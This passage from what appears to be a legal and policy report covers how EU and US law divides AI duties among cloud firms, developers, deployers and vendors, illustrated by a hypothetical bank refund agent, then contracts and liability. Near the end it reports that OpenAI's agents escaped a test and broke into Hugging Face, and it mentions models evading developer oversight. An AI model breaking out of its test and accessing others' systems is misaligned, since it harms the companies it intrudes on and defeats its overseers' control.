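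The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export scheme that BIS never enforced. The scheme would have let cloud companies obtain more chips in many countries if they met strict security and reporting standards. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also abolished the special authorisation for trusted data centres. The United States thus removed one reward for providers with good security while tightening the checks on their customers.

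European law requires providers to find out less about their customers. The EU's AI Act does not require companies that only rent out machines to check customers for large training runs or to be able to shut them off. Heim and colleagues mention an EU duty for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, which could show where large facilities are but not who uses them. The EU and Britain oversee critical suppliers to banks, as described earlier, to keep services running. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether companies sent on chips or servers in breach of their rules, but those cases concern hardware rather than oversight of what customers train.

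### What companies have accepted

Among large cloud companies, Microsoft has gone furthest in publicly supporting these duties. In 2023 it called for checks on customers who use powerful AI computing, and Egan and Heim counted on its support to persuade other companies and governments. But supporting a future rule is a weaker commitment than promising to act without one, and no large cloud company appears to have accepted all four roles.

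Nvidia, which sells chips to cloud companies, has indicated that it will not supply customers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*, citing CNBC. This limit resembles an older BIS rule that required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. In 2025 Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese firms and that American authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. It did so a month after the Commerce Department asked it for records.

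Cloud companies' standard terms already give them considerable power to suspend customers. AWS, for example, bans illegal activity, incitement to violence and attacks on other computers, so it can suspend a customer whose agents break into another company, once it knows about the break-in. The bans do not depend on how much computing a customer uses, so a large training run does not by itself break them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add safety conditions to their terms without waiting for a law, but a provider that did so alone might lose customers to competitors.

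### Secrecy, mistakes and rivals

Customers have good reasons to object even if nobody reads their data. A competitor who knew how many chips a developer rents, and when they all start working together, could estimate when the developer's next model will arrive and roughly how large it will be. Detailed measurements from individual machines could reveal more. Foreign customers also have to consider what a government might demand. Heim and colleagues note that US surveillance orders in 2022 gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

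Heim and colleagues reply that the duties would cover only a few large corporations, and that providers already hold most of the information. They suggest that a provider report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, it could report to the customer's own government. These limits would help, but governments could widen the scheme later. The 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer from the start.

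The objection is more serious when the cloud company is also a competitor. Google develops Gemini and rents machines to Anthropic. A legal duty to watch for large training runs would give Google an official reason to study its rival's activity and, in a dispute, to interrupt it. Heim and colleagues worry more that a provider will ignore violations by its own developers or by a partner in which it has invested. They propose inspections, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and, if necessary, limits on such partnerships.

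Both problems are reasons for some separation between the staff who check customers and the staff who build models. The American custody rule is a precedent. Under it, an adviser that wants to avoid surprise examinations of a related custodian must keep the two firms' staff and supervisors apart. A regulator could require the same separation for Google's compliance staff, and could reserve for itself any decision to shut off one of Google's competitors.

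A mistaken shut-off can hurt people who have never dealt with the cloud company. If a provider cuts off a developer that serves thousands of businesses, they all lose the service, and the hypothetical bank's refund agent stops working. Heim and colleagues would let providers begin with milder steps, such as slowing a workload or reducing the number of chips, and would give customers a way to appeal. A provider could reasonably pause a suspicious training run on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a service that people are using, because a developer can usually resume training from a saved copy and lose only time and money, while a hospital may need its system within minutes.

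Customer checks may drive some customers to foreign providers. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy XDesign predicted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* that the 2024 proposal would push customers towards data centres run by non-American companies, and that Chinese users would hide behind American front companies. Heim and colleagues also worry that customers will move abroad, and suggest that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. The November 2026 rule applies some of that pressure, because foreign data centres that refuse to identify their customers may be unable to buy chips. But it gives other countries no say in the rules, and Heim and colleagues thought a lasting scheme would need international agreement.

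Small deployments are the hardest case for these duties, as proponents largely concede. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much computing power, and they leave such models to other safeguards. The refund agent would also stay far below any computing threshold that Heim and colleagues discuss, even if it paid all 400 false claims.

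## How legislation divides duties between developers and deployers

The refund agent is too small to fall under any rule based on computing power, but a law can still regulate it by placing duties on the companies that build and use it. The European Union's AI Act does this, and its duties depend mostly on what a system is for. California, New York and Illinois have instead placed duties on the developers of the largest models.

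### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its two main roles are the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the Act, defines both broadly. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

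A general-purpose model, such as Claude, can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The finished product is called a system. Anthropic is the provider of the Claude models, while a software company that builds a complaints agent on Claude is the provider of that agent, even though it did not train a model.

A company that builds an agent for its own use is also a provider, because using a system oneself counts as putting it into service. The hypothetical bank assembled its refund agent from a developer's model and a cloud company's agent software, so it is probably both provider and deployer. If it had bought a finished agent from a software company, it would be only the deployer.

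The AI value chain includes more roles than developer and deployer. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes companies that provide foundation models from those that fine-tune them, integrate them into products or deploy the results. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's roles suggest.

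Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

### The refund agent under the Act

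Refunding bank fees is not on the list, so the refund agent is not high-risk and the bank has only light duties. The bank must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that the bank need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. If the agent interacts directly with customers, the customers generally have to know that they are dealing with AI. This disclosure rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

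The AI Act does not require the bank to cap refunds, keep the agent's logs or have a clerk approve payments. If all 400 false complaints succeeded, the bank would lose 14,000 euros without breaking the Act. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bank that loses its own money endangers none of these. DORA and other financial rules deal with that risk.

### Turning the agent into a credit scorer

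Suppose the bank starts using the agent to score loan applicants. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The agent therefore becomes high-risk, even if its model, software and machines stay the same.

If the bank had built the agent, it would already be the provider. Buying the agent would not protect it from the provider's duties either. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

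1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

A bank that tells a purchased refund agent to score borrowers changes the agent's purpose and becomes its provider, even without retraining it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) similarly warns companies that use general-purpose tools for high-risk work or create an agent to sift job applications.

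Before putting a high-risk system into service, its provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act, and register it in an EU database. Data Protection Report points out that companies will find it harder to assemble the documentation once development is complete, as it is for the bank's refund agent.

The table shows how the duties would change if the bank had bought the agent from a software company that marketed it only for complaints.

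| Company | Agent pays refunds | Bank uses the agent to score borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model for companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also assesses risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents. | Keeps these duties and must agree in writing what information, access and help it will give. |
| Software company | Is the provider. Designs the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI. | Is no longer the provider of the bank's version. Must help the bank, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. |
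| Bank | Is the deployer. Supports its staff's understanding of AI. | Is provider and deployer. Documents and assesses the system, then oversees it, monitors it, keeps logs and suspends it if necessary. |
| Firm that only rents out machines | Has no specific duty. | May have to make a written agreement, if machine rental counts as a service used in the system. |

It makes sense for the bank to take on most of the new duties, because it chose the new purpose and the software company may not know about it. But the bank must then document a product that another company designed. Article 25 therefore requires the software company, as the original provider, to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing.

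The software company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the software company's help under that part of Article 25.

Such a clause is easy to write, so sellers might disclaim every use that could cause trouble. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this tactic. If a seller presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk from the start. The seller would then be its provider, and a bank that used it for credit scoring would ordinarily be only the deployer. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a seller whose advertisements showed the agent assessing loan applications.

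The Commission published these non-binding guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation, and was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until those settle the details, a buyer has a practical reason to read the seller's advertisements as well as its contract.

### Suppliers, split systems and updates

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but these would do little for a small bank's weak bargaining position because their use would be voluntary.

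The rule exempts tools and components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require the developer of an open-weight model to have an agreement with every company that built a high-risk system on it. This seems unworkable because thousands of companies can download the model without contacting the developer.

A bank can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work between programs. Suppose the refund agent rated each customer's reliability and a separate program used the rating to decide on loans. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft guidelines treat such linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A clerk's approval would not change the classification, because the rules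 already require human oversight of high-risk systems.

The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply to models that change often. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If the developer replaced the model that the bank's credit scorer uses, the system could change even if the bank did nothing.

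The bank could prepare by describing future model updates in its first assessment. It might allow a new version only if that version passed a test on old loan applications, like the test on old complaints suggested earlier. The bank would then have a good argument that an update that passed was a planned change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the rules must allow for frequent changes, and reports that the AI Office was also developing guidelines on this subject.

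### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank would have to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. It would also have to ensure that the input data was relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controlled that data. Loan applicants would have a right to know that the bank was using a high-risk system to help decide on their applications.

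Deployers must also monitor the system. If the bank had reason to think that the credit scorer endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Deployers therefore have a legal duty to stop using such a system, and may have to do so when the software company's support staff are unavailable.

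Deployers must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit-scoring system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin could therefore cause a serious incident, even without a hack or hardware failure.

A deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if it controls them. OpenAI and AWS keep many prompts for only 30 days. The duty does not cover a deployer that leaves the logs with a platform and never asks for a copy. Without the logs, the bank could not easily explain an old loan decision or check a complaint about bias.

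Under the Act, a bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial firms counts as having met the general monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with the documents those rules already require. This reduces duplicate paperwork, but ordinary governance rules may not cover how to detect that a model has begun to treat similar applicants differently.

### Duties that follow the model

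Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act apply to providers of general-purpose models whether their customers use the models to score borrowers or to refund fees. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements to companies that build on it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions.

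The Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers of open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

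A company that modifies somebody else's model rarely becomes its provider. Under the threshold in the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that can't estimate the original figure should instead apply a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

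Suppose the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on old complaints containing 100 million tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The bank's fine-tuning would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. If the developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the bank would need 50,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach a third of that. Even if the bank did not know the original figure and used the lower of the fallback thresholds, the limit would be about 800 times the compute its fine-tuning needs.

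The threshold keeps thousands of ordinary businesses from taking on the duties of model developers. Even a company that exceeds it has to document only its changes and the new training data. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A short fine-tuning run can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and a company that did this would usually stay far below the threshold. It would have a provider's duties only if it also supplied a system covered by the Act's other rules.

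Supervision is divided in a similar way. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many systems built on them by the model's developer or another company in the same group. National authorities supervise most other deployers. For a bank's credit scorer, one regulator could therefore hold the developer's tests while another examined the loan decisions, so the two would have to share their findings.

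### When the duties begin

The amendments delayed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now as follows.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission, including fines; general rules on disclosing the use of AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance by general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
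| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as credit scorers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

A high-risk system on the market before the Act's cut-off date can be exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though the exemption may not last long for an agent that receives frequent updates.

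Until December 2027, a bank that turns its refund agent into a credit scorer does not have the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it still has to follow data protection, consumer credit and banking law.

### Firms that only rent out machines

The Act's list of "operators" contains providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. It has no category for infrastructure providers, so a cloud company that only rents out processors and storage falls outside the list. A cloud company that sells its own model or a finished agent is a provider, and one that resells another company's agent may be a distributor.

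A cloud provider that rents out computing power may still fall under the rule on supplier agreements, which covers "services" used in a high-risk system. A bank's credit-scoring system uses the machines it runs on, so "services" could include renting them. A narrower reading would cover only services that shape the system's behaviour. That reading seems more sensible for basic computing, since the cloud provider can tell the bank little about how the model assesses a borrower. The bank does need to know about outages and security, but an ordinary cloud contract can cover those.

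The developer of a model with systemic risk can also pass security demands to its cloud company by contract. The developer must protect the physical infrastructure but often doesn't own the building, so it would need assurances from the owner about locks, staff and access.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, adopted in 2022, applies more directly. It covers cloud companies and data centres, generally those of medium size or larger. They must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and their senior management must approve and oversee how they do so. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

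NIS2 therefore makes part of the "securer" role in Heim and colleagues' scheme compulsory in Europe. It does little for the verifier and enforcer roles, because it protects the cloud company's own services from disruption and intrusion. If a paying customer's agent attacked another company while the cloud's systems worked normally, the company under attack might have an incident to report, but the cloud company might not.

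The Commission has proposed changes to NIS2, but they were not yet law when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026. Negotiators had separated the two sets of changes, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### American laws for large developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers based on the models they train, not how those models are used. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

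Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if an agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it on that ground.

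New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 places its duties on large developers too.

None of these laws would give the hypothetical bank a new duty, whether its agent refunded fees or scored borrowers. The developer would have to consider whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, which would not include an unfair loan refusal. The laws also leave out smaller specialised models below the computing threshold. Their narrow scope has an advantage, since a state can check the published plans of a few large companies much more easily than it can inspect every business that uses AI.

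### A developer's internal use

Laws that regulate the sale of a product may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act still excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If an agent escapes from a test that its developer meant to isolate, the test does not clearly fit this definition.

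The Commission narrows this gap by treating a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that decided which customers' accounts to close would probably count, but one that only wrote code for its successor might not, even if it had access to the developer's most sensitive systems.

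The duties for systemic risk also apply during development. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the computing threshold, and must assess risks that arise from developing the model as well as from selling it. It is less clear how far these duties cover an unreleased agent's actions inside the company. The Commission has begun to ask about such matters, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

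SB 53 deals with internal use more explicitly. A large developer's published plan must cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to test those assessments.

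### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of its use

Developers object to broad duties because they can't foresee everything their customers will do. Deployers object that they can't inspect a model's training or fix its faults. Both complaints are fair in the credit scoring example. The developer can test whether the model treats identical applications differently when only the name changes, and can fix any fault it finds for every customer at once. Only the bank knows which applicants it rejected, which borrowers repaid and whether it gave the score too much weight.

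As adopted in 2024, Colorado's AI Act divided duties between the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give deployers information about risks and limitations. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people when it helped make an important decision about them, such as whether to approve a loan, and offer a way to appeal an unfavourable one. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

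The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state rules on AI models but keep state rules on their use. A state could still require a bank to explain why it refused a loan, but probably could not require a model's developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. Developers would not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Federal rules on models would also become much more important, because states could no longer fill any gaps in them.

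Rules on models would be difficult to separate from rules on their use. For example, a duty to tell a bank about a model's weaknesses applies to the developer, but its purpose is to make the bank's use of the model safer. If courts treated this duty as a rule on models, states could hold the bank responsible for using the model carefully but could not entitle it to the information it needed to do so.

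The EU's division seems better for this example because it bases the bank's duties on its purpose and the developer's duties on its model. Its weakness is that the exchange of information between them still depends heavily on contracts and on exclusions that the seller writes. Stronger minimum terms would help smaller deployers more than another general statement that both sides share responsibility.

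### Guidance written for agents

The AI Act's high-risk list says little about how much freedom an agent should have. Singapore addressed that question in January 2026 with its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to assess risks in advance, limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and set points at which a person must approve an action. It also recommends that they divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and with outside companies such as model developers and tool suppliers.

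In May 2026, American and allied cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on agentic AI that is also advisory. Neither document creates a penalty for a bank that ignores it, but a regulator or court could use such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Singapore's framework is more useful for the refund agent than the AI Act's high-risk rules because the framework's advice does not depend on whether refunds appear on a list of high-risk uses. It supports both the clerk's approval and the ledger limit suggested earlier for the bank.

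## Contracts and liability: who pays when an agent causes harm

The AI Act and the American laws on large developers set duties in advance and back them with fines. Fines go to the state, so they don't repay anyone who lost money. Whether the bank can recover a loss from its suppliers depends on its contracts with them, while an injured stranger has to rely on liability law.

### What suppliers promise

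AI companies promise business customers more protection against copyright claims than against an agent's mistakes. The protection is usually an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses or legal costs. From January 2024 Anthropic promised to defend paying business customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringed a patent, trademark, copyright or trade secret. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made similar promises about copyright, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

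Anthropic's promise did not cover outputs that the customer had modified, or claims that arose from combining Claude with technology from other sources. Agents nearly always combine a model with other software, so a customer would need to ask how broadly the second exclusion applied. Even without these exclusions, an indemnity for intellectual property would not cover the cost of 400 false refunds.

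Contracts usually cap liability for other losses. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all limited most liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. A bank that had spent 60,000 euros on model access in that period could normally recover no more than that, and only if the supplier had breached the contract. Software companies have long sold their products "as is" and disclaimed liability, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains. Under terms like these, a supplier does not breach the contract when its model treats a false complaint as true.

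Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The word "solely" seems meant to rule out any sharing of the loss. AWS, by contrast, tells Bedrock customers that they are "responsible" for the output, which could mean only that they must check it.

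Customers also take on duties about how they use the model. Anthropic's new usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact decisions that affect people's rights and wellbeing. It applies even if the customer gets Claude through a cloud company. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a public chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to its users' behaviour. The bank's own terms should therefore let it exclude an account holder who abuses the complaints system.

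### The chain problem

Suppose the hypothetical bank had bought its agent from a small software vendor instead of building it. The vendor pays a developer for access to the model. The bank would want the vendor to accept liability for the agent's mistakes, but the developer may not have made a matching promise to the vendor.

Suppose the bank pays the vendor 200,000 euros a year and has negotiated a cap on the vendor's liability of twice that amount. The vendor pays the developer 40,000 euros a year for the bank's share of model use, and the developer caps its liability at a year's fees. If a change to the model costs the bank 300,000 euros, the vendor may owe all of it but can recover at most 40,000 from the developer, so it would have to cover the other 260,000 itself.

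One such loss might be bearable. But if the vendor had sold the same agent to ten similar banks, one change to the model could hurt all of them in the same week. The vendor would be 2.6 million euros short, which is more than the 2 million it earns from those banks in a year. Even a bank that had negotiated a generous liability cap could be unable to collect what it was owed because the vendor was bankrupt.

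Vendors argue that they buy models on standard terms they can't realistically negotiate. They can't see what the developer trained the model on or test every possible output, and they often learn of changes to the model when everyone else does. Customers reply that the vendor chose the model, built its product around it and charges for the whole service. The customer may have no contract with the developer.

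A legal commentary on Mondaq compares this with an earlier dispute over cloud computing. Software providers argued that a failure at their cloud company was like a power cut and should not count against them. Customers objected, and providers eventually managed the risk through spare capacity, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. The risk from models is harder to manage this way, because a cloud failure stops the service, whereas an agent can keep running but make different decisions after a developer retunes its model. A second data centre can restore a stopped service, but a second model might judge the same complaints differently from the first.

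The vendor's argument is a good reason not to guarantee every decision. It is a poor reason to refuse promises about things the vendor controls, such as the agent's permissions and logs. The compromise that Mondaq's commentary recommends separates the two, and for the refund agent it might look like this:

| Issue | What the vendor promises | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside agreed limits | A remedy if the agent exceeds them, for example by paying too large a refund | Losses caused by the bank's own instructions or settings |
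| Decisions within the limits | An agreed workflow and a measured standard of performance | Individual mistakes that stay within the standard |
| Changes to the model | Prompt notice, tests and a suitable substitute | The choice to accept the change, or to restrict or suspend the agent |
| Records | Logs of what the agent did | The work of reading them |
| Exit | A refund and help with moving the work if the agent can't meet the standard | A fallback that works in the meantime |

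The standard has to be something both sides can measure, such as the agent's results on the bank's 500 old complaints. Suppose the vendor promised that the agent would pay no more than 3% of the 200 false ones. The old model paid 4 of them (2%), so it would pass. The new one paid 18 (9%), so the bank could suspend the agent and demand a fix.

If the fraudsters used a trick that did not appear in the old complaints, the agent could pay all 400 false claims without the vendor breaking that promise. The bank would bear the 14,000 euro loss, so it would still need its own limit in the ledger.

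A large customer can also ask the developer for direct rights, such as audit access or promises about data, to supplement the vendor's obligations. According to Mondaq's commentary, individual negotiation with a developer may not always be feasible. It probably isn't feasible for a small bank.

### People who signed nothing

A contract can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. In the earlier example, fraudsters opened accounts in the name of a woman who had never dealt with the bank. If the law gives her a claim against the bank, the words "solely responsible" in a supplier's terms affect only whether the bank can pass the cost on to the supplier.

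Executives often misunderstand vendor indemnities, according to an article in Observer. An indemnity is a vendor's promise to repay its customer if somebody sues. It doesn't prevent the lawsuit, almost certainly has a cap, and doesn't bind the customer's own customers or its regulator.

A stranger's main route is a negligence claim. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October described its elements as a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The stranger may also have a product liability claim if the AI system counts as a product and was defective or came without proper warnings.

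Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with someone else. The bank and its vendor could each use that last argument against the other.

Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, describes a harder case, in which one company's agent can choose a second company's agent for part of a task, and that agent can call a third, without anyone having picked the combination in advance. Product liability has rules for the maker of a component and for the company that assembles the finished product, but they were written for cases where the assembler chose the parts. Courts can hold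 several wrongdoers liable together, but they need to know what each contributed to divide the loss between them. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require records that trace a task from one agent to the next.

Companies have little reason to voluntarily record handoffs between their agents. In Observer's example, a chain of medical agents delivers the wrong drug. Each company's log shows that its own system worked, but none shows what passed between the systems. A record of the handoff would help the patient, but it would also expose the company at fault to a lawsuit.

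### Three cases that are often cited

Jake Moffatt bought plane tickets after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. When he claimed the difference in fare, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

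The decision was final, but it came from a tribunal that handles small claims and does not set binding precedent. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. The case concerned only the deployer, and nobody asked the tribunal whether the company that built the chatbot should share the cost.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be directly liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and claims that it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

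"Agent" in this case means a company that acts for another company. The possible agent is Workday, not its software, so the ruling fits the view that software can't be a legal agent. If other courts follow the same reasoning, a vendor whose product makes decisions for its customers could face claims from the people the product rejects, however carefully its contracts place responsibility on the customer.

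In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot maker and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with an AI companion. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which did not operate the chatbot but, the mother alleged, had contributed technology and support.

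The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial or appeal, so the rulings bind no other court. The claims against Google still matter to model developers because they show that a supplier further up the chain may have to defend itself even if another company ran the product.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation will soon settle some of these questions. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers strictly liable, so the injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

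The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over a network. It also covers components, including intangible ones. Suppose a family buys a household agent to tidy their files, and it deletes ten years of photographs because of a defect in its model. The company that sells the agent is the manufacturer. The model is probably a component, so its developer can be liable too if the seller chose to build it in and its defect made the agent defective.

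If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the family can demand the full amount from either, and the company that pays must recover the other's share itself. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the family, but they can agree on how to divide the cost between themselves.

The directive also addresses the shortage of evidence that makes AI cases hard to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that kept no logs would have nothing to disclose and might struggle to rebut the claimant's account.

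Manufacturers can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, or an update to it, that was still within their control. A developer that retunes a hosted model every month could therefore be liable for a fault it introduced long after the sale. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

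The directive excludes many losses, including those in the refund agent example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use for professional purposes. Financial loss alone doesn't count, so an account holder who never received her 35 euros would have no claim. Neither would the bank, nor a company hacked by another firm's agents.

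Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt from the directive, but a business that builds such software into a product is still liable for the product. For harms the directive doesn't cover, Europeans have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The suits against OpenAI

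In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing, but others have filed lawsuits.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused someone to access them, in breach of California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on AB 316 to counter the argument that the agents acted on their own.

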